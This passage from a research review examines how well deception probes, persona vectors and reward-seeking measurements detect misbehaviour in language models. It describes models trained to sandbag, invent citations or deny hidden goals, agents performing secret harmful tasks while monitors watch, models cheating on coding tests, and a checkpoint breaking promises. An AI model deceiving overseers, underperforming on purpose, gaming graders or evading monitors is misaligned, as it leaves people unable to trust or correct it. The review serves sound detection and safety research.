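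*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) extracted an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and applied it after fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made the model misaligned. Steering raised the model's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, which was still far higher than before fine-tuning.

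## Deception probes tested outside their training data

A deception probe scores individual answers to flag those in which the model states something it believes to be false, whereas a persona vector describes the model's general tendencies. Researchers train deception probes on lies they have prompted or trained a model to tell, and hope the probes will also detect lies the model tells without such prompting or training.

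### Training pairs and a threshold

Much of the later work builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers. They gave a language model scientific facts, each one once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They left out the last five tokens of each fact, so the statement could still have ended truthfully or falsely, and recorded the activations h at one layer. Logistic regression then found weights w and a constant b that separate the two groups:

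token score = w·h + b

A new answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores. If three tokens score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, the answer scores 0.6. The probe flags the answer if its score is above a threshold, which the researchers chose so that only 1% of ordinary chat answers would be flagged.

According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the facts are true under both instructions. The "dishonest" half of the training data therefore contains no false statements and differs from the other half only in its instruction.

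The test scenarios were more elaborate. In some, the model played a character with a reason to deceive. In others, it acted as a trading bot reporting to its manager after using an illegal tip, or it deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). GPT-4o labelled each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous (Yoo and Skapars, 2026, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*).

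The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected the threshold, detection on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

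An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 98 ordinary answers each have 100 tokens that score 0.1, and two short answers each have five tokens that score 0.6. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score 0.6, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is 0.1. Flagging answers that score above 0.1 produces two false alarms in 100 answers, a rate of 2%. Keeping the rate to at most 1% requires raising the threshold to 0.6, which misses lies that score between 0.1 and 0.6. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so this kind of error would not affect it.

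### Other kinds of lies

Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the role-play scenarios, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on the other scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one version of the insider-trading scenario, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those scenarios scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception there, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that worked mainly for role-play.

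Ying and colleagues found the same pattern with probes trained on true and false statements. These probes worked across facts, logic, fiction and ethics but were near chance (about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of lies together did well on each, but this is useful only if developers can collect examples of every kind in advance.

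The benchmark *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets that vary the subject of the lie and the reason for it. Cooney and colleagues write that both probes and a method that asks the model unrelated questions performed near chance on it in many settings. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies in one dataset about hazardous knowledge.

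Cooney and colleagues then compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies that models were fine-tuned to tell. They made 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or underperforming on maths questions in English, and trained them to deny these behaviours when asked. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5. The "instruction-pair probe" is the one by Goldowsky-Dill's group. Most figures are medians, but the judge's figure for prompted lies is the range across the two base models.

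| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | activations at the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | probabilities of yes and no | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge (GPT-5.5 Pro) | text, including the model's reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The instruction-pair probe failed partly because its threshold, which was based on ordinary chat, no longer separated lies from honest answers. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers.

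Cooney and colleagues also used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to make a model hide what it knew about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe still scored 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

Weak models don't explain the detectors' failures. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies from more capable models.

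### Personas, obedience and likely answers

An instruction to deceive can change the activations and, separately, make the answer false:

```
probe score ← instruction to deceive → false answer
```

A probe that has learned only to recognize the instruction will seem to detect lies whenever the two occur together.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models answered factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a persona that holds the opposite view. At first, the true and false answers followed different system prompts. They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so the prompt no longer differed between true and false answers.

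Further tests reversed other common associations with truth. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. In another, the model plays a game that rewards wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

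| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | False answer more likely | False answer obeys format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-play probe by the same team | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
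| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fourth probe could not use the prompt as a cue in training, and giving both answers the same prompt hardly affected it. It still ranked almost every pair backwards in the formatting test. The other probes did worse when both answers shared a persona prompt. This drop has several possible causes, because under that prompt the true answer is also less likely and breaks the instruction to stay in character.

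The new probe's training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so its perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 under the persona prompt is better evidence of generalization, since its training data included no personas. Other cues probably still affect the scores. On Gemma 4, the did-you-lie probe passed all the reversal tests but scored 0.171 under a shared persona prompt.

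*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in four other languages. The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers repeated the test after padding the honest prompts with filler. This removes length as a cue, but the instructions still differ in wording.

### More training data and comparisons with text monitors

The strongest positive results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, balancing true and false answers and controlling for length. Most of the probes were larger than a linear probe and read several layers, and some read many tokens. After an answer, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for one prewritten reply from its score for the opposite reply. This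 cancels the effect of anything in the conversation that changes both scores equally.

The probes were tested on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful one too. In the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe identified harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

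The text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the probe read the agent's activations, which can reflect the secret instructions. However, a probe that detected only those instructions would also flag steps before the agent began the harmful task, and the researchers counted these as false alarms.

Text monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning, so probes are most useful for models whose text reveals little. On prompted lies, the text judge used by Cooney and colleagues scored 0.98 for Kimi K2.6, while the instruction-pair probe scored 0.84. For Llama 3.3 70B, the judge scored only 0.53 and the probe again scored 0.84.

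Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on models' denials of hidden goals, mostly using models from Cooney's group. Each model denied its own goal, which was a lie, and goals it did not have, which was honest. The table compares the probes with self-report, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to answering yes or no when asked whether it was truthful. The last column shows the share of lies that the largest probe caught with at most 2% false alarms.

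| Hidden behaviour | Linear probes (AUROC) | Largest probe (AUROC) | Self-report (AUROC) | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Underperforms on maths | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
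| Assumes the user is female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Recommends one cloud company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

Self-report needs no trained probe and did about as well overall as the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.90 and still have a low detection rate, as happened with the model that promotes itself.

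In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. Every type of probe separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The true and false answers differ in wording, so an official tone could have helped the probes. That cue is unavailable when a true and a false denial use the same words.

### Whether the labelled lies are lies

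All these scores depend on knowing which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. Their critique concerns strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Chughtai had also worked on the 2025 probe.

A false answer alone doesn't show that a model intends to deceive. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may have learned only to link the name with wrong answers, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Lies told in role-play are also ambiguous. When Smith and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a guard hiding a security breach from the president, it added stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction. The insider-trading scenario also assigns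 the model a character, so a probe that detects lies there may be detecting role-play rather than deception.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. After being told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini kept to that identity under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think its beliefs about itself had really changed, in which case its false answers were honest.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the persona would believe it. They reason that a false answer can harm users whatever caused it. If the definition depended on the persona's beliefs instead, some of these answers would count as honest, and some results scored as probe errors could be scored as correct.

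Labelling is easier when the target is known falsehoods rather than intent, but it still requires establishing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues examined a *Liars' Bench* dataset that pressures models to answer dangerous questions incorrectly. A checking model disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (0.66 + 0.87)/2 = 0.765. In an earlier version of this dataset, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which does not seem to be an attempt to deceive.

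To get firmer labels, Cooney's group kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. One model used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. This is fairly convincing evidence of a belief, but the method selects lies that some monitor can already detect, and it gives an advantage to judges that read the model's reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied a similar filter, so neither study can estimate how well probes detect lies that the model's reasoning doesn't reveal.

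Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether probes work on strategic deception, though they do not claim that probes will fail. They consider it quite possible that current models do not deceive strategically at all in natural settings. They still think these difficulties can be overcome and recommend studying agents on complex tasks, which may provide firmer examples of goal-directed deception than single replies.

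### Changing the direction and changing the surface

There is little evidence that the directions these probes read cause deception. Yoo and Skapars say they did not remove their directions while the model was running, so they can't tell whether the model uses them. The steering experiments by Ying and colleagues, described earlier, don't provide this evidence either, because steering along their most general truth direction did not make the model favour correct answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that deleting linear directions only partly removed the information that distinguishes lies, but that experiment tested what a classifier could still read, not whether the model lied less.

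A probe could still detect deception reliably using a feature that doesn't cause it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to false statements regardless of who makes them. This feature would be a by-product of lying, but it would be useful as long as it appeared with every lie. They expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, in which case a single by-product may not accompany them all.

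There is more evidence about surface changes, and it is mixed. In SHADE-Arena, rewording the follow-up question changed a probe's AUROC by at most 0.06 for Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, but by up to 0.33 for the 2-billion-parameter model. By contrast, several probes' rankings reversed in the persona and formatting tests.

The best-controlled comparison uses the model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to recommend one cloud company only when the system prompt says that the customer is on the enterprise tier. The model denies this goal to customers on both tiers, so its denials are false for enterprise customers and true for free-tier ones. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier ones, though the prompts differ in a single line. The probe gave low scores to the model's honest denials of other goals under the enterprise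 prompt, so it wasn't simply recognizing the word "enterprise". The topic may still have had some effect, since free-tier denials of this goal tended to score higher than those honest denials of other goals (AUROC 0.745).

The result for the model that underperforms on maths is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when asked in isolation. When they put an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the example also gives visible evidence that the model's denial is false. The probe was trained mostly on lies that contradict earlier text, so it could be detecting that contradiction instead.

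### Using a probe without knowing what it reads

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that a detector, used alongside other methods, helps find bad behaviour even if it responds only to something correlated with lying. The "strong hope" is that it supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible, but think the strong hope is far out of reach with current methods.

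They defend the weak hope by arguing that developers want to prevent harm whatever the model believes, and a moderate signal can help with that. For the argument to hold, the correlated cue must also accompany harmful behaviour in actual use. The threshold must work there too, so honest examples from the intended setting matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds on the same data they used for scoring, so their detection rates assume that such examples are available.

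False alarms also limit what a probe can be used for when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, about the median result for the hidden goals. Among a million answers, it flags 400 lies and 19,980 honest answers. Only 2% of the flagged answers are lies, so a flag alone is not enough to accuse a model of lying. But a flagged answer is about 20 times as likely to be a lie as a random one, so the probe can help select answers for a slower monitor or a person to read. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes take far less computation than strong text monitors, which makes them suitable for this first pass.

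An unflagged answer provides much less information. In the same example, the chance that an answer is a lie falls only from 0.10% to 0.06% when the probe does not flag it. An audit could miss even more if a model lies only in a particular persona. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that the probe may find nothing while that persona is inactive.

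## How to test an internal signal that is claimed to forecast behaviour

A developer who wants to rely on a persona vector or a deception probe needs to know how well it will work on models and inputs that nobody has tested yet. The problems in the earlier studies suggest a procedure for finding out:

1. Write down the behaviour to forecast, and the simplest rival predictor, before training any models.
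2. Train models that differ in several settings, with several random seeds for each combination.
3. Report the association within each setting and the worst case, as well as the figure for all models together.
4. Add negative controls.
5. Change the signal itself by at least two routes, and record the side effects.
6. Keep back whole kinds of shift and whole training methods for the final test.

### The target and its rival

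Most signals involve choices, such as which layer to read, which questions to ask and where to set the threshold. These need to be fixed before anyone sees the results, because someone who chooses afterwards can often find a combination that works. For example, the Rényi sharpness scores were computed with whichever order q gave the highest correlation on the same networks they were tested on. The target also needs to be fixed in advance, so "misbehaviour" has to be defined as a rate on a stated set of questions, with a stated judge grading the answers.

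The internal signal should be compared with a predictor that a developer could use without looking inside the model. This could be validation accuracy for a trained network, the model's confidence for a single answer, or a description of the training data for a fine-tuned model. Such predictors can perform well. Li and colleagues tested three ways to predict which of their small transformers would apply the nesting rule to new strings of parentheses. They fitted predictors on 150 networks and scored them on the other 120, then repeated the test, holding out every network with one combination of depth and weight decay.

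| Predictor | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen combination |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 15 numbers summarizing attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

On the random split, the training settings alone predicted better than either internal signal, so there was no reason to look inside the networks. On an unseen combination, the settings were little better than guessing, but the internal signals were still useful. A study that reported only one of these results would have misled readers who needed predictions for the other case.

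### Seeds within each setting

Training several copies with identical settings but different random seeds rules out every training setting as a confounder. The comparison is informative only if the copies behave differently. They often behave alike on familiar data, but can differ greatly when the data shifts. In some of Li's experiments, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data moved accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

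Li's group also checked the association within each combination of depth (two or three layers) and weight decay that produced a mixture of behaviours. In every combination, the typical network without a nesting head did no better on the new strings than the bottom quarter of networks with one. Whether a network has a nesting head therefore helps predict its performance on the new strings even when its depth and weight decay are known.

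The report should include the worst case because an average can hide a complete failure, as it did for all 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested. It should also give the number of comparisons and a less extreme figure, such as the 90th percentile.

### An example with 48 models

Suppose a developer fine-tunes 48 copies of one language model, each with a different seed, half on ordinary advice and half on a mixture that includes careless advice. The signal is how far a model's activations shift along some direction, and the target is the share of 1,000 unrelated questions that the model answers harmfully. The numbers are invented, and only the training data varies apart from the seed, to keep the arithmetic short.

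| Training data | Signal, mean (SD) | Misbehaviour, mean (SD) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice, 24 models | 2.0 (0.5) | 10% (5 points) | 0 |
| Careless advice, 24 models | 4.0 (0.5) | 30% (5 points) | 0 |
| All 48 models | 3.0 (1.12) | 20% (11.2 points) | 0.80 |

Each mixture's averages are 1 unit and 10 points from the overall averages, either both above or both below, so the covariance is 1 × 10 = 10. Dividing by the two overall standard deviations gives a correlation of 10/(1.12 × 11.2) ≈ 0.80. All of this correlation comes from the difference between the mixtures, as in the earlier example with six training runs.

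The 48 models gave 48,000 answers, but the sample size is 48. Each model has one value of the signal, and extra questions only measure its misbehaviour more precisely. With two models, the correlation would be 1 or −1 however many questions they answered. For n models and an observed correlation r, the usual approximate 95% interval is

tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3) )

| Estimate | 95% interval |
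|---|---|
| All 48 models, r = 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| One mixture, 24 models, r = 0 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
| Both mixtures' within-group estimates combined, r = 0 | −0.29 to 0.29 |
| Wrongly counting 48,000 answers, r = 0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

Forty-eight models are enough to establish a strong pooled correlation, but not to rule out a modest one between seeds. Narrowing the combined interval to ±0.1 would take about 390 models.

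Asking more questions still reduces measurement noise. At a true rate of 30%, 1,000 questions give a standard error of 1.4 points, which is small next to the 5-point spread between seeds. With 50 questions it would be 6.5 points, and the noise could hide a real correlation. Repeating a question helps less than adding a new one, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Nadaf therefore treats each distinct prompt, rather than each answer, as the unit when comparing misalignment rates.

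Comparing pairs of models also inflates the apparent sample size. Forty-eight models form 1,128 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in 47 of them. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports intervals computed by resampling whole models alongside intervals computed by resampling pairs, so readers can compare the two.

The 48 copies also share a base model, so for a claim about language models in general they are closer to one case than to 48. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often small models failed to refuse harmful requests, the pretraining run for 32%, and the final training stage's seed for only 19%.

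### Changing the signal by two routes

The signal could still affect misbehaviour despite the zero correlation between seeds, because the differences in signal between seeds might be mostly measurement noise. To test this, the developer lowers the signal in the careless-advice models from 4.0 to 2.0, the average for ordinary advice. If the signal causes the difference in misbehaviour between the mixtures, misbehaviour should fall from 30% to about 10%.

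| Careless-advice models, 24 per row | Signal | Misbehaviour | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.0 | 30% | 71% |
| Signal lowered while the model answers | 2.0 | 29% | 70% |
| Random direction changed by the same amount | 4.0 | 30% | 70% |
| Signal held down during new training runs | 2.0 | 31% | 71% |

With a standard deviation of 5 points and 24 models per row, the difference between two independent rows has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Neither route produced a fall close to 20 points, so the signal does not mediate the difference. These models could only loosely bound a correlation, but they are easily enough for this test because the intervention moves the signal by four times its standard deviation between seeds.

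If misbehaviour had fallen to 12% by both routes and the knowledge score had not changed, the developer could have concluded that the direction accounts for most of the difference. If the knowledge score had dropped to 40% as well, the result would have been ambiguous, because a badly damaged model may stop giving both harmful and useful answers.

Two routes are necessary because each has side effects and their results can disagree completely. Nadaf eliminated misalignment by removing a group of persona directions from the activations throughout training. Removing the same directions from the gradient instead left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), steering models away from a persona direction while they trained on bad medical advice made them more misaligned, but steering with a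 matched random direction did not. Depending on the route, an experimenter could have concluded that such directions are essential, irrelevant or protective. As with sharpness, such results show only the effect of each procedure.

The random direction in the table is one kind of negative control. Another is a change in training that does not affect behaviour, such as a different optimizer or more steps on harmless data. A signal that moves as much under these changes as it does when behaviour worsens will raise false alarms. Zhang and Louis ask developers of new generalization measures to run such checks routinely, and the checks also make sense for signals in language models. As in their audit, the test also needs cases where the signal should rise, such as models known to behave badly.

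### New shifts and new training methods

Splitting models or questions at random makes the test set resemble the training set, which is why Li's settings-only predictor seemed to perform so well. A signal that is supposed to work in new conditions should be tested on an entire language, kind of lie or type of corruption that was not used to design it.

The signal also needs to be tested across training methods. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compared two ways to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, made the model broadly misaligned and moved its activations toward the misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning on the same data did not make the model broadly misaligned, and it moved the activations away from that direction. When the researchers used an independent probe for the direction,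 both methods gave negative values, though the value for full fine-tuning was still lower. A warning threshold of zero would therefore have flagged the misaligned model with the original probe but missed it with the independent one.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They matched how often the quirk appeared within each family of models, then tried to discover it from activations. Success varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk or base model to another.

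One tool was a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It identified a model's quirk in 41.1% of trials on average, but in only 16.3% when the model had acquired the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Reordering the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested this way. A study that varied only the random seed would have found the tool's results stable and missed most of the variation.

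### Models with known dispositions

To test a signal for a hidden disposition, researchers need models whose disposition is already known. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made such models for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A reward-seeking model tries to satisfy the automated grader that scores its outputs during reinforcement learning. Whenever the grader rewards what users want, this model behaves identically to one that tries to serve its users.

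To separate the two, the researchers changed a model's information about the grader by fine-tuning it on invented memos, news articles and papers. These documents described the grader's preferences but never showed a model acting on them. One preference was about Python code, where a programmer can build a list with a compact "comprehension" or a longer for-loop.

Instilling a single belief gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be doing so to satisfy the grader or because it has inferred that users like them too. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference when it read about a fictional European regulation and reasoned that the leadership must want it to comply. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the documents might simply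 make comprehensions more salient to the model.

The researchers therefore trained two copies with opposite pairs of beliefs:

| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| The grader prefers | comprehensions | for-loops |
| Users prefer | for-loops | comprehensions |

grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the shares are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. Anything that makes both copies write more comprehensions by the same amount does not change the gap.

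To check the method, Højmark's group trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. They gave the original model tasks in which these parties' preferences conflicted, told it which party to serve, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then had it rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared as its own goal, and fine-tuned on the result. Before using the versions, they checked what each one optimized for. The versions' own answers to that question named the intended party 82% to 99% of the time, and in new conflicts the versions served that party 67% to 72% of the time.

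On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the intended party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, the gap for the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its goal least firmly. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

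Models from outside the team gave a stricter test. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The gap grew during the run when one of the two parties was the grader. It changed much less in comparisons without the grader, which served as a negative control. The growth was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others. They also instilled beliefs about who wanted honesty. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the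 task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

The four checkpoints come from one run, so they provide only one sample for the claim that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. A gap of zero on a new model would also be hard to interpret, because the documents might have failed to instil the belief. The belief training also had side effects. After it, the three versions served their intended party in only 37% to 46% of new conflicts, though far more often than either other party.

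The grader gap measures behaviour, but researchers could use the same models to test an internal signal. A probe for reward-seeking should give a higher value for the grader-pleasing version than for the user-pleasing one, even though both had the same kind and amount of training. Szablewski's results suggest repeating this test with versions made by several methods, including imitation of another model, because success with one method is weak evidence of success with the others.

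### Three objections

These tests are largely too expensive for pretraining the largest models, since nobody will repeat a frontier training run 48 times to evaluate a probe. Fine-tuning is more affordable. The o3 experiments on coding style alone used 144 fine-tuned models, 36 for each of four checkpoints. For questions about pretraining, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) recommends open model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, so a developer who skips part of the procedure should make a narrower claim. Comparing the signal with a simple alternative takes little compute and can end the inquiry early.

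Another fair objection is that no intervention changes only the signal. Rescalings that leave all of a network's answers unchanged come closest, but they can only show that a quantity has no effect of its own. The best available evidence that a signal does have an effect is agreement between several ways of changing it that have different side effects, together with matched random controls. This evidence supports a causal role but does not prove one, because the methods may share an unmeasured side effect.

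The third objection is that a signal doesn't have to cause a behaviour to forecast it, and the results from Li's networks support this. Of the two- and three-layer networks with a nesting head, 96% applied the nesting rule to most new strings, even though the more common type of head worked against the rule. However, 32% of the networks that followed the rule had no nesting head. Anyone who only wants to know which rule a network will follow can use this signal as it is.

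A non-causal signal works only while something else keeps it correlated with the behaviour, and a new training method may end that correlation. Huang and colleagues found that causal features usually predicted errors better under distribution shifts, but the later results on computer code were mixed, so causal signals can't be assumed reliable either. A developer who only wants to forecast behaviour can skip the interventions, but still needs to test the signal on held-out shifts and training methods.

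### Evidence for each use

| Use of the signal | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Ranking models from a familiar recipe | Better predictions than the rival on a new batch from that recipe |
| Choosing among copies with the same settings | An association between seeds |
| Forecasting behaviour in new conditions | Success on held-out shifts and training methods, with the worst case reported |
| Selecting models or answers for closer checks | Detection and false-alarm rates in the setting of use |
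| Changing behaviour through the signal | Interventions by at least two routes, with side effects |
| Declaring a model safe because the signal is low | All of the above that apply, and very few misses on models known to be unsafe |

A signal that works for one purpose may not work for another. The signal in the 48-model example could help an auditor recognise models trained on that careless advice, but steering against it would achieve nothing. Training against a signal can also make it less reliable, as the persona-vector experiments suggested.

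Using a signal to declare a model safe requires the strongest evidence. Suppose a signal catches all 24 unsafe models in a test. A signal with a true miss rate of 12% would still catch all 24 about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a miss rate just below 12%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require testing about 300 unsafe models without a miss, and the result would apply only to models that became unsafe in similar ways.
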